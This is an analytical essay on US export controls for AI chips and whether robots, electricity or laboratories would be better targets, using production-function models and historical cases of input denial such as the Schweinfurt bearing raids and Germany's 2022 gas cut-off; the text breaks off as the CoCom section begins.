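# Export controls beyond AI chips when robots, power or laboratories are the bottleneck

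## Why chips are controlled and why other inputs might matter

An export control requires a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. The bureau can require a licence for an item, such as a chip above a set level of performance; for a destination; for a use, such as a supercomputer in China; or for a company, which it puts on a blacklist called the Entity List. American goods stay under the rules after the first sale, so a firm in Singapore that resells a controlled chip may need a licence too. Officials refuse almost all applications under a "presumption of denial", but may approve many under "case-by-case review".

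Since 2022 the United States has used these powers to keep advanced AI chips from China. AI chips are the processors that train and run AI models, and their processing capacity is called compute. A country with more compute can run more copies of a model at once. If each copy can do a person's work, it is in effect an AI worker, and the country's chips determine how many it has. But AI workers also need other inputs. A model that plans factory work needs robots to carry out the plan, a model that designs drugs needs a laboratory to test them, and both need electricity. If one of these runs short before chips do, a government that controls chips may be controlling the wrong input.

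### The chip controls from 2022 to 2026

The policy dates from 7 October 2022. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*, the Bureau of Industry and Security put advanced chips, and computers containing them, on its control list and required licences for goods bound for supercomputers or chip production in China. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explained that the rule covered a whole industry and not just the army because, under China's strategy of "military-civil fusion", the armed forces draw so freely on commercial firms that a control on military buyers alone cannot work. The early rule relied heavily on interconnect speed, the rate at which chips pass data to one another. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, manufacturers could avoid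 the controls by understating that speed or selling chips with adjustable settings. In October 2023 the bureau reinforced the limits on buying and making advanced chips. A further package in December 2024 added 140 entities to the Entity List, by the count in CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, and extended the controls to the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips depend on.

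In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule as one of its last rules. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) summarised it as a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips plus a new control on the weights of closed AI models (the numbers that make up a trained model). The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and withdrew it in November 2026. It kept the older chip controls but loosened them for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), officials review sales of these chips to China case by case, provided among other things that the sale does not reduce the production capacity available to American customers. Outlook India's *US Approved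 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that companies asked to ship 3.4 million such chips between December 2025 and May 2026 and won approval for 879,000. A Commerce official told Congress in July that shipments had begun but were very few, and Nvidia says it has since stopped them.

Chinese developers could still rent chips abroad, because for nearly twenty years, as Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* notes, providing cloud computing did not count as an export. A developer could use Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre, for example, without any chip entering China. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 restricts such rentals by controlling exports of the chips themselves. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that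 provides more than a set amount of compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another restricted country. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips on the conversion in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The largest training clusters already held hundreds of thousands of chips in 2025. Data centres that were serving such customers before the rule have 90 days to obtain a licence. Exporters now also need licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates to that list. American-owned buyers in the five countries and some preapproved buyers in the Emirates are exempt. The rule is interim and open to comment until 19 January 2027.

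The effect of chip controls depends heavily on enforcement. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, forecast that rented capacity abroad would make up a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites these figures from Nikkei Asia. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* reports the same group's estimate that smuggling would add a further 7 per cent by the end of 2027. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded to a Senate committee that computers containing his company's chips had been smuggled into China and blamed a supply chain too complicated to track, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

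### Ten times the compute, ten times the workers

Lennart Heim, who studies compute and AI policy, argued that chip controls matter even if Chinese models catch up in *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap*, an influential RAND commentary first published on 29 April 2025. He wrote that China would probably match American models that year, because even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models, and a country with much less can still put enough into one flagship project. He compared China to a manufacturer with few production lines, which can make a good product but cannot make many. In his view, the shortage limits how many companies can work at the frontier, how many experiments they can run, and how many users they can serve.

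Heim then turned to "virtual employees", AI systems that do the work of a remote colleague. The number an economy can deploy depends on its compute. He argued that the United States, with roughly ten times China's compute, can deploy proportionally more of them in drug discovery, logistics, industrial robotics and AI research itself, and that this advantage compounds as the virtual employees raise productivity.

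If a country has compute *C*, gives a share *s* of it to running AI workers, and needs an amount *c* for each, it can run *N* = *sC*/*c* workers. Ten times the compute gives ten times the workers only if *s* and *c* are the same in both countries. If Chinese developers learned to run an equally capable worker on half the compute, the American advantage in workers would drop from tenfold to fivefold, even if neither country's stock of chips changed.

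The tenfold figure is imprecise. Heim's chart puts the American share of compute at 77 per cent and the Chinese share at 12, a ratio of about 6.4. Both numbers date from the spring of 2025 at the latest, before the H200 decision and most of the dispute over rented chips. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, drawing on Stanford's 2026 AI Index, gives a newer figure that does not measure how much compute each country can use. It credits American firms with 96 per cent of world compute capacity in the last quarter of 2025, but it sorts chips by the company that designed them (Nvidia 67 per cent, Google 18, Amazon 11), so an Nvidia chip in a Chinese data centre counts as American.

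A chip lead depends on usable compute, which is hard to measure. If rented foreign capacity is a quarter of China's total, a tenfold American lead calculated from only the other three quarters is actually 7.5-fold. Single events can also shift the ratio. Heim estimated that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC gave China the equivalent of about a million H100s by making some three million chip dies for Huawei through a proxy company. If all 879,000 chips that Washington approved for sale in 2025 and 2026 had shipped, they would have added nearly as much again.

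### Why ten times the workers may not mean ten times the output

Even a firm tenfold lead in AI workers would not guarantee a tenfold lead in output, because other inputs can run short. Economists call two inputs complements when each makes the other more useful, as bakers and an oven do in a bakery. Once the oven is full all day, though, hiring more bakers hardly raises the number of loaves. The oven has become the bottleneck, the input so scarce that adding more of the others does little.

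AI workers plan, design, analyse and write. Some of that work, such as software, is a finished product, but much of it is only a step towards something physical. Suppose ten AI workers can propose a thousand worthwhile drug experiments a week, which is as many as the available laboratories can run. A hundred AI workers could propose ten thousand, but the laboratories would still run only a thousand. The extra workers would raise output only by helping to pick better experiments or get more out of each one. Three of Heim's four examples depend on physical inputs in this way, since drugs need laboratories, logistics needs vehicles and warehouses, and industrial robotics needs robots. In the fourth, AI research, experiments run on chips, so both the AI workers and their experiments need compute.

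Heim put no number on output. He wrote that the advantage has to be "leveraged strategically", and he located the real American strength in the capacity to integrate AI across the economy. The complement objection applies to reading his tenfold workforce as a tenfold economic effect. The extra workers may still be useful, since they might redesign the experiment to need less laboratory time or replace some of the experiments with simulation. How much of this they can do depends on the elasticity of substitution, the ease with which one input can replace another, and reasoning from the bakery example can't tell us what that is.

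A shortage of electricity reduces the number of AI workers, because chips need power to run, whereas a shortage of robots or laboratories reduces what each worker can achieve. Denying China the better chips also means it gets less computing from the same electricity. Heim estimated that matching a cluster of 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs, which would use more energy.

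The objection also depends on which country has the bottleneck. It applies first to the United States, which has the surplus of chips. A country with more AI workers than its robots and laboratories can keep busy gains little from more chips. China could be in the reverse position. If it has plenty of factories, robots and power but few chips, then chips are its bottleneck, and each one it fails to get holds it back considerably. In that case, a shortage of robots and laboratories in the United States would be a reason for Washington to build more of them, not to relax the chip controls. Chip denial loses its force only if China, too, would run out of something else before it could use the extra chips.

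### Denial, import bans and industrial policy

People who agree that robots or power equipment matter often recommend quite different policies, all described as being tough on China. One is denial, which means restricting exports so that the rival gets less of an input, as the chip rules do. Denial works to the extent that the denying country and its allies control the supply. With chips they largely do. Besides the American share of chip design, American Action Forum puts 89 per cent of the value added in chipmaking equipment in the United States, Europe and Japan. Without such control, the main effect of denial is that the denying country loses sales. Denial can also lead the rival to restrict its own exports in return. In November 2026 China extended a pause on its curbs on exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in chips and military equipment. A week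 earlier, its Commerce Ministry had warned of countermeasures to the new chip rule.

An import ban keeps a rival's goods out of the home market. US measures on connected vehicles and on Chinese-made cranes at American ports, which Blank Rome's *Breaking down the Latest National Security Tech Regulations* lists among efforts to secure the technology supply chain, also target foreign goods used at home. Such measures may be justified by fear of sabotage or a wish to protect domestic makers, among other reasons. But a ban on Chinese robots would leave those robots available to Chinese factories. It would also leave American factories with fewer robots, or more expensive ones, until domestic makers caught up, which would worsen the bottleneck if robots are what the United States is short of.

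Industrial policy expands a country's own supply through subsidies, government purchasing or faster permits, but does not reduce a rival's. It may still be the most direct remedy for a country with more AI workers than it can equip, because it makes the chips already in place more productive. A shortage of robots therefore does not by itself favour export controls on them, and might instead favour building more.

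### What "beyond chips" means in Washington

American policy already uses the phrase "beyond chips", though not for robots, power or laboratories. In American Action Forum's account, it covers chipmaking equipment, remote access through the cloud, and AI models themselves, after the Trump administration restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's most advanced models in 2026. Bills before Congress follow the same lines, and The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes four of them. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a larger say in changes to the chip rules, and the Chip Security Act would make chipmakers track where their processors end up. The Match Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking tools. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026,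 would give the Commerce Department explicit authority over rented compute. At the start of December 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that lawmakers of both parties were pushing to write chip restrictions into the annual defence bill.

All of these measures concern either the supply of compute or the models that run on it, so they strengthen Washington's existing control over compute. They do not cover robots, power equipment or laboratory instruments. Those goods have different makers and buyers, and there is no reason to assume that a method that works on chips would work on them.

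Whether robots, power or laboratories are a better target than chips depends on how short of them China is, who else could supply them, and how soon China could make its own. Timing also matters, because all three take years to build. A bottleneck only postpones the effects of the American lead in compute if that lead lasts until they are ready. If China has closed most of the gap in chips by then, the lead will have shrunk before it could have much effect.

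## What production models imply about denying chips

Economists use production functions, formulas that give a country's output for any amounts of its inputs. A function with only two inputs can show when denying a rival chips would greatly reduce its output and when it would have little effect. The size of the effect in a real economy is harder to estimate because it depends on how easily one input can replace another and how much of the work AI can eventually take over.

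### Two inputs and one elasticity

Let *C* be the AI work that a country's chips can do and *X* the complement, say robots or laboratory time. A standard way to combine them is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution function:

*Y* = [*aC*^(−*r*) + (1 − *a*)*X*^(−*r*)]^(−1/*r*), where *r* = (1 − *σ*)/*σ*

*Y* is output, *a* is a weight between zero and one, and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is 0.5 and AI work becomes 10 per cent more expensive relative to robot time, firms use about 5 per cent less AI work per hour of robot time. When the elasticity is close to zero, firms need the inputs in nearly fixed proportions, like lorries and drivers, so the scarcer one limits output. At one, the formula becomes *C*^*a* × *X*^(1 − *a*), and doubling the chips raises output by the same percentage however few robots there are. Above one, a country can produce something even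 without one of the inputs.

With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, *r* equals one and the formula shrinks to:

*Y* = 2*CX*/(*C* + *X*)

If *X* is 1, more chips push output towards 2 but never past it, which is the bakery with the full oven.

The effect of export controls depends on the output elasticity of chips, the percentage by which output rises when chips rise by one per cent. Taking logarithms gives ln *Y* = ln 2 + ln *C* + ln *X* − ln(*C* + *X*). One per cent more *C* adds one per cent through the second term and subtracts *C*/(*C* + *X*) per cent through the last, so the elasticity is *X*/(*C* + *X*). Chips therefore matter more to a country the more of the complement it has relative to chips. The output elasticity of the complement is likewise *C*/(*C* + *X*), so the two elasticities always add up to one.

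A power shortage lowers *C* itself, because chips and electricity are in turn two inputs with a low elasticity between them.

### A leader short of robots and a rival short of chips

Suppose the leader has ten units of AI work and one of the complement, while the rival has one unit of AI work and three of the complement. The numbers are invented and the units arbitrary. The leader produces 20/11, or 1.82, and the rival 6/4, or 1.50. A tenfold lead in AI workers, like the one Heim described, gives the leader only 21 per cent more output than the rival. To that extent, people who doubt the value of the chip lead are right.

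Doubling the leader's chips raises its output by 5 per cent, to 1.90. Doubling the rival's chips raises its output by 60 per cent, to 2.40, so the rival overtakes the leader even if both double their chips at the same time.

Halving the rival's supply of chips reduces its output by 43 per cent, while halving its supply of the complement reduces output by 20 per cent. A government that could restrict only one of them, and found both equally easy to restrict, should deny the rival chips, even though its own economy is severely short of the complement. The leader's shortage of robots does not affect how much a chip is worth to the rival.

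The answer changes if the rival is the one short of robots. If it has one unit of AI work and only 0.2 of the complement, halving its chips cuts its output by 14 per cent, while halving the complement cuts it by 45 per cent. With this function, denying chips does more damage than denying the same fraction of the complement if the rival's *X* is larger than its *C*, and less if it is smaller.

So scarce complements weaken chip denial only if they are scarce in the rival's economy. A leader that is short of complements at home has a reason to build more of them, because doubling its complement from one unit to two raises its output by 83 per cent, compared with 5 per cent from doubling its chips.

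### What a different elasticity would change

The value of 0.5 makes the arithmetic easy, but nobody has measured the actual value for AI work and robots. The table shows how much output falls from halving each input at other values, with equal weights throughout.

| Elasticity of substitution | Rival short of chips (*C* = 1, *X* = 3): halve chips | Same rival: halve complement | Rival short of complement (*C* = 1, *X* = 0.2): halve chips | Same rival: halve complement |
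|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 49% | 10% | 4% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 20% | 14% | 45% |
| 1 | 29% | 29% | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 20% | 34% | 36% | 17% |

When the elasticity of substitution between inputs is below one, denying the scarce input always does more damage than denying the plentiful one, and the difference grows as the elasticity falls. At one, it makes no difference which input the government denies. Above one, denying the plentiful input does more damage, because the rival could otherwise use it in place of the scarce one.

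A low elasticity can support chip controls as well as count against them. It means that a leader with too few robots gains almost nothing from more chips (at 0.3, doubling them adds less than a fifth of one per cent in the example), but it also makes a chip shortage more damaging to a rival that has robots standing idle. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) argues that when an economy is only as strong as its weakest link, improving the other links raises output slowly, but damage to a single link can reduce output a great deal. He is writing about sabotage by hackers, but an export control on a scarce input works on the same principle.

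### Jones and Tonetti's weak links

Economists have tried to measure how strong such limits are across the economy. Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I*, a March 2026 draft marked preliminary, models output as the result of many tasks, each done by people or machines, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between tasks. A firm switches a task to machines when their cost falls to that of people, so it gains nothing at the moment of the switch. It gains afterwards, as machines keep improving faster than people.

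To apply this to American history, Jones and Tonetti needed to know which tasks machines had taken over and when. Official productivity accounts don't record this, so they had OpenAI's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks of each industry and estimate how automated each was in each decade. They call this measurement "heroic". They estimate that the automated share of tasks in private business rose from 33 per cent in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023, and that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If automation had stopped in 1950, 87 per cent of later productivity growth would not have happened. These results depend heavily on Deep Research's estimates. If the true rate of automation was half Deep Research's estimate, the minimum gap between the rates at which machines and people improved falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

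The evidence for a low elasticity is better. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.3, and newer estimates of 0.4 to 0.7. In their model, these figures are upper limits for the elasticity between tasks, because firms can also respond to prices by automating more.

They also point to the share of American business income that goes to computers. It rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s and has since dropped to 3.0, while the number of transistors on a chip has grown 50 million times since the 1970s. If computers could easily replace other inputs, the resulting fall in the price of computing should have raised their share. Under perfect competition, an input's share of income equals its output elasticity, so 10 per cent more computing equipment would now add about 0.3 per cent to output. That estimate covers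 every kind of computer, though, so it is weak evidence about chips that run AI workers.

Their best-known calculation asks what would happen if software became unlimited and free. Split all tasks into two groups and let the first group account for a share *s* of the economy. When the supply of the first group becomes infinite, it stops holding anything back and its term drops out of the production function. Output rises by a factor of:

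(1/(1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*))

Software is about 2 per cent of American GDP. If the elasticity of substitution between software and other inputs is 0.5, infinite software would raise GDP by about 2 per cent. If it is 0.3, the gain would be less than 1 per cent. Jones and Tonetti then repeat the calculation for all cognitive work that a person could do remotely at a computer, which they put at a third of GDP. An infinite supply of that work would raise GDP by about 19 per cent at an elasticity of 0.3 (their draft rounds this down to 18) and by 50 per cent at 0.5. At 0.75, GDP would more than triple.

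Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) also reports a gain of 19 per cent, but from replacing half of all inputs. The formula gives that result only if the elasticity is about 0.2. A modest change in the elasticity, which economists can estimate only roughly, therefore offsets a large change in how much work AI does.

The formula also applies to the two countries in the example. AI work has an output elasticity of 1/11 in the leader's economy, so infinite chips would raise its output by 10 per cent. In the rival's economy the output elasticity is 3/4, so infinite chips would quadruple output. The result that infinite software adds 2 per cent applies to a country that already has a lot of software relative to everything else. Jones and Tonetti use American data and give no output elasticity for chips in China, which a policy of denial depends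 on.

The calculation also holds the set of automated tasks fixed. In the second half of the paper, Jones and Tonetti let automation spread as new ideas improve machines and those machines help produce more ideas. When they fit the model to private business as a whole, American growth rises from 2 per cent a year to 2.5 per cent by 2075. A second version assumes that the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where machines outpaced people by 9.5 percentage points a year. Growth then passes 6 per cent by 2030, approaches 10 per cent by 2040 and becomes infinite by about 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

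These dates are not forecasts accurate to the year. In an earlier version of the paper by Jones and Tonetti, output in 2060 was 19 per cent higher than it would be without the acceleration. In the slow case of the March draft, incomes are 13 per cent higher. In slides Jones showed in May 2026, growth in the fast case reaches 13 per cent by 2040.

The paper is useful for chip controls mainly as evidence that elasticities below one are common and that they hold back growth for decades. It models a single economy without foreign trade and counts chips, robots and buildings together as capital. The scarce input in its model is human labour, which export controls on robots or power equipment would not restrict.

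### Disputes over the elasticity

Much of the criticism concerns how long bottlenecks last rather than the figure of 0.3. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Dominic Coey (2026) objects that in Jones and Tonetti's model new ideas improve all tasks through one common stock of knowledge. He argues that in practice companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where they have the most to gain. The model also has no digital workers, so Coey suggests adding AI labour that grows with investment as a third way to do each task. This would directly relieve the slow growth of human labour. He also doubts that parameters fitted to the past forty years would stay the same once AI helps researchers find and combine earlier work. He offers no estimates and concedes that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them.

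His point about directed research gives a government reasons both for and against denying chips. American firms with more AI workers than robots would put money into robots, which would make their surplus of chips more valuable. But denial also increases the reward for getting round it, so Chinese firms with idle robots would put money into chips, or into models that need less computing, and each success would weaken the controls.

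A July 2026 post on the blog Bayesian Investor goes further. It argues that the elasticity "ceases to matter once the weak links are no longer human labor", and expects robots that can do general physical work about as well as a typical person around the end of this decade. On that view, the American economy would be growing by at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. The post offers thin evidence for its timing. It cites two demonstrations of dexterous robots and the rapid progress of AI at cognitive tasks, which it assumes will carry over to physical ones. Its stronger point is that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect of recent AI.

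Even if the robots arrive on time, the elasticity would still matter to export controls. Robots that replace people become the new complement, and the elasticity affects how much a country suffers from having too few of them or too little electricity to run them. The post itself predicts weak links after 2030, mostly things like energy. It disagrees with Jones and Tonetti mainly about how fast the complement grows.

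### If compute can do all the essential work

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo raises a more basic challenge in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He asks what an economy looks like once AI can do every kind of work, given enough compute. In his model, either people or computers can do each type of work. The compute needed to replace one unit of human effort ranges from small to enormous depending on the work, but it is always finite, and the supply of compute grows without limit.

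Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if output cannot keep growing unless that work grows too or becomes infinitely valuable. His examples are producing energy, moving goods and advancing science. Hospitality and the arts may be supplementary, meaning an economy could grow forever with a fixed amount of them. He then shows that compute eventually contributes to all bottleneck work. If people alone did some of that work, their part would stay fixed as compute grew and would limit output, so moving some compute there would raise output. This remains true until no bottleneck depends on people alone.

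From then on a worker is worth the compute that his or her work saves, and human effort and compute simply add up. In the case where all work is a bottleneck:

output = *A* × (compute + the compute equivalent of human work)

Here *A* is the output that one unit of compute yields. If people still do some supplementary work, it adds a further term that does not grow with compute. As compute grows, people's contribution becomes negligible and output grows at the same rate as compute, so the output elasticity of compute, which was 1/11 for the leader in the example, approaches one. A country with ten times the compute then produces about ten times the output, provided *A* is the same in both countries.

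Suppose that, in the example, four units of AI work can make one unit of the complement, perhaps by running the factories that build robots. The leader now does best to divert 5.33 of its ten units, which leaves it with 4.67 units of AI work and 2.33 of the complement. Its output rises from 1.82 to 3.11, and doubling its chips would add 71 per cent to output, compared with 5 per cent without the new technique. The rival with one unit of AI work and three of the complement gains nothing from the technique, since it has no AI work to spare, and chips remain its bottleneck. In this version, the leader benefits a good deal from its chip lead, and denying chips to the rival is as effective as before.

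All this depends on AI being able to produce the complement. Restrepo assumes that computers can control whatever machines physical work requires, and where necessary he treats "compute" as a bundle of computing and energy. But a country with ten times the chips and the same electricity does not have ten times the bundle. His result suggests that compute would be the scarce factor in the long run, but it does not show that chips alone would be.

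Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) make this objection more generally in *Discussion*, their comment on Restrepo's paper in the same conference volume. In Restrepo's production function, doubling labour and compute doubles output, with no other input needed. They reply that materials such as rare earths may limit growth whatever AI can do, and that his results require AI to replace materials, space and energy as well as people. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, had also allowed for scarce factors that no investment can reproduce. The kind of scarcity matters for chip denial because AI workers might in time help build more robots and laboratories, which would make a shortage of those more temporary than a shortage of land or ore.

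Thompson and colleagues also doubt that compute will grow fast enough to reach Restrepo's end state soon. The yearly improvement in what a dollar buys in microprocessors fell from 48 per cent in 1994–2004 to 8 per cent in 2008–2013. They cite a study of computer vision which found that people would remain cheaper than automation for many tasks for decades, even if the cost of automating them halved every year. Better algorithms may help. By their figures, algorithmic progress between 2014 and 2023 was worth a 22,000-fold increase in the compute used to train language models, compared with a 45-fold gain from more efficient hardware. Supporters of chip controls should worry about that difference too, because algorithms cross borders far more easily than chips.

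Physical work may be the last to be automated. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) modifies Restrepo's model so that physical tasks can need much more compute than mental ones. They often do, because moving and handling things is easy for people but hard for machines. If these tasks need enough compute relative to what is available, people will keep doing them for a long time. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) instead identifies the lasting bottleneck as the cost of having people check AI's work. If that is right, trained human judgement is also a complement, which a government can build up at home but has little means of denying to a country the size of China.

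Jones and Tonetti's full-automation case reaches nearly the same result as Restrepo's model, with output proportional to capital. The two differ on the decades before that. While essential tasks still need people or scarce machines, extra chips help a country that already has many less and less. Once AI can produce what the country lacks, extra chips become valuable again.

### If AI services cross borders

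The analysis so far includes only the AI workers that run on a country's own chips. A Chinese manufacturer that buys AI services from abroad also uses AI workers, which a count of chips in China would miss.

If the leader in the example sells one of its ten units of AI work to the rival, its own output falls from 1.82 to 1.80, or by 1 per cent, while the rival's rises from 1.50 to 2.40. The unit is worth about fifty times as much to the rival as to the leader, and any price between those two values leaves both better off. With free trade, the leader would keep selling until AI work was equally productive in both places, at 2.75 units for every unit of complement. The rival would then use 8.25 of the eleven units, although the leader would still own ten elevenths of the compute. After the rival paid the market price for the units it bought, it would have an income of 3.37 and the leader 2.50,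 each more than it had alone.

This does more than the dispute over elasticities to weaken the argument that chips give a country a national advantage. When AI services trade freely, chip owners earn rental income, but the larger gains go to whoever has the factories, robots and laboratories to use the services. A control that blocks chip exports but still allows the services to be sold raises the rival's costs without by itself limiting its workforce. The restrictions on remote access and on foreign use of American models therefore matter a great deal.

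The objection has limits. A government that relies on foreign AI services can lose them overnight, whereas chips it owns keep working. The seller can also partly see how the customer uses the service, and no army would want to design weapons on a rival's servers. Chips under a country's own control therefore still matter most for secret or military work. They matter less for ordinary commerce, which would account for most of the economic output that Heim's "virtual employees" might add.

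A bottleneck at home leaves the case for denying chips intact, but the fiftyfold difference in value makes denial harder to enforce. The worse the leader's shortage of robots, the less its surplus chips earn at home and the more its companies could gain by selling, renting or smuggling them abroad.

Complements can cross borders too. An American drug company can send its candidate molecules to a laboratory in China, and an American factory can buy Chinese robots. If the leader in the example buys one of the rival's three units of complement, its output rises from 1.82 to 3.33, while the rival's falls only from 1.50 to 1.33. The rival would sell at any price above 0.17, and the unit is worth 1.52 to the leader. An import ban on those robots would eliminate this gain. But if the leader came to depend on them, the rival could withhold them while losing very little itself.

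## What past attempts to deny essential inputs show

The examples above assume that a government can halve a rival's chips or robots at will. In practice, the rival can draw on stocks, change designs and try other sellers, and it often starts doing so before the cut takes effect. How much this helps varies a great deal. Germany lost about half its ball-bearing capacity in 1943 with almost no effect on arms production. A year later, Allied bombing of its synthetic-fuel plants left the army so short of fuel that it planned an offensive around fuel it hoped to capture.

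### German ball bearings, 1943

Bearings let shafts turn with little friction, so nearly every vehicle, aircraft and machine tool contains them. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* records that on 18 May 1943 the Allied chiefs approved the plan for a joint British and American bombing campaign against Germany. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), an official inquiry, reports that the plan gave first priority to the aircraft industry and added bearings because they were an important component.

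Between August and October 1943, American bombers largely destroyed the plants around Schweinfurt, which made about half of Germany's ball bearings. The Americans lost many aircraft and crews. According to a column on the economics site VoxEU, the raids had almost no effect on German war production. A member of the U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey's staff, looking back in American Heritage's *Bombs Away* (2024), also recalled no lasting difficulty for the Germans.

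The economist Mancur Olson explained the failure in a 1962 article on target selection, which VoxEU summarises. German manufacturers had been using ball bearings in many places where plain bearings, which have no balls or rollers, would do. They switched to plain bearings in those places and kept the ball bearings for machines that needed them. The authorities moved workers and equipment from other industries to rebuild the lost capacity at scattered sites. *Free exchange*, a column that discusses Olson's work, adds that large stocks of bearings gave Germany time to build the new plants and eventually to redesign many weapons to work without ball bearings.

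Olson blamed the choice of target on models that assume fixed proportions between inputs (an elasticity of substitution of zero). In such a model, every input that production requires looks like a crippling target, even if the economy needs very little of it. He objected that a good may be essential in some uses and only a convenience in others, so an attacker who destroys half the supply mostly eliminates the less important uses.

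Germany also had spare capacity. The Survey found that much of German industry worked a single shift throughout the war and that many machines were partly idle. Germany may still have escaped more narrowly than the totals suggest, since some factories kept going by sending motorcyclists to Schweinfurt to fetch cases of bearings. American investigators concluded after the war that lasting damage to an essential industry required repeated attacks.

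Olson thought economic warfare could sometimes work. He expected a rich economy that lost part of its supply to protect itself through substitution, because it could give up the less important uses. Germany's fuel supply in 1944 was different. Germany had no oil of its own and had already used up the obvious substitute by building a synthetic-oil industry. It lost access to Romania's oilfields in August, and repeated bombing that summer pushed supply permanently below consumption.

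Planners made the opposite mistake with electricity, sparing German power stations because they believed the grid could make up local losses from elsewhere. Postwar investigators found that the system had been precarious from the start of the war and that heavy attacks on it would have seriously damaged arms production.

### Russian gas in Germany, 2022

In 2022 Russia withheld gas from Germany, which had bought about 55 per cent of its gas from Russia, mostly by pipeline. Germany had no terminal for importing liquefied gas by ship. The head of the chemical company BASF asked whether Germans wanted to destroy their entire economy. Industry feared that a gas shortage would stop the production of glass, then of bottles, and then of medicines.

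On 7 March 2022, less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, the economist Rüdiger Bachmann and his co-authors forecast that a complete cut-off of Russian energy imports would leave German output 1 to 3 per cent lower in the first year than it would otherwise have been. Studies paid for by trade unions and business associations forecast losses of 6 to 12 per cent. The German government kept buying, but Russia cut flows through the main gas pipeline in June and stopped them at the end of August.

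Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, compared the forecast with the outcome. German GDP grew by nearly 2 per cent in 2022, despite falling by 0.4 per cent in the last quarter, and then stagnated through the first three quarters of 2023. Gas consumption between July 2022 and March 2023 was about 20 per cent lower than in earlier years. Industry cut its use by 26 per cent and households by 17 per cent. Output in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals and glass fell by as much as 20 per cent, but total industrial production declined only slightly, partly because firms could import products that take a lot of gas to make.

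Moll and Schularick helped write the original forecast, so they are not neutral judges of it. The comparison is also imperfect, because nobody can observe how Germany would have done with Russian gas, and GDP does not fully capture what households lose when imported gas becomes more expensive. But the evidence fits the low forecast much better than the high ones, because a 12 per cent loss would mean that the economy would otherwise have grown by around 12 per cent, which is absurd.

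The reason is partly arithmetic. Moll and colleagues use the same kind of production function as the previous section and give gas a weight of 1 per cent. If the elasticity of substitution is zero, a 20 per cent cut in gas reduces a country's output by 20 per cent, but if the elasticity is even 0.05, the loss is only 2.7 per cent. The table shows that their formula gives much larger losses for deeper cuts.

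| Elasticity of substitution | Output lost with 20% less of the input | With 50% less | With 80% less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| 0.05 | 2.7% | 36% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 18% | 67% |
| 0.3 | 0.3% | 1.7% | 14% |

A formula this simple is not reliable for cuts of 50 or 80 per cent, but the pattern still matters. Germany stayed in the first column because it replaced much of the missing gas with supplies from other countries, including American liquefied gas shipped through Dutch terminals. Without new suppliers, losing 55 per cent of its gas at an elasticity of 0.05 would have reduced its output by more than a third. Flexible factories and lower thermostat settings could make up for the remaining shortage, but probably not for the full loss of gas.

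Policy also helped. In his *Discussion of The Power of Substitution* (2023), Hassan points out that such forecasts assume governments preserve price signals and incentives, and that many governments have done worse. If the German government had held gas prices down for everyone, glassmakers and households would have had less reason to save gas.

### CoCom and the Soviet Union, 1949 to 1994

The closest precedent for the chip controls is CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. The United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan used it to agree on which technologies to keep from the Soviet bloc, including computers, telecommunications systems, metalworking machinery and power-generating equipment. These had both civilian and military uses, and the West hoped to keep its military lead by withholding them.

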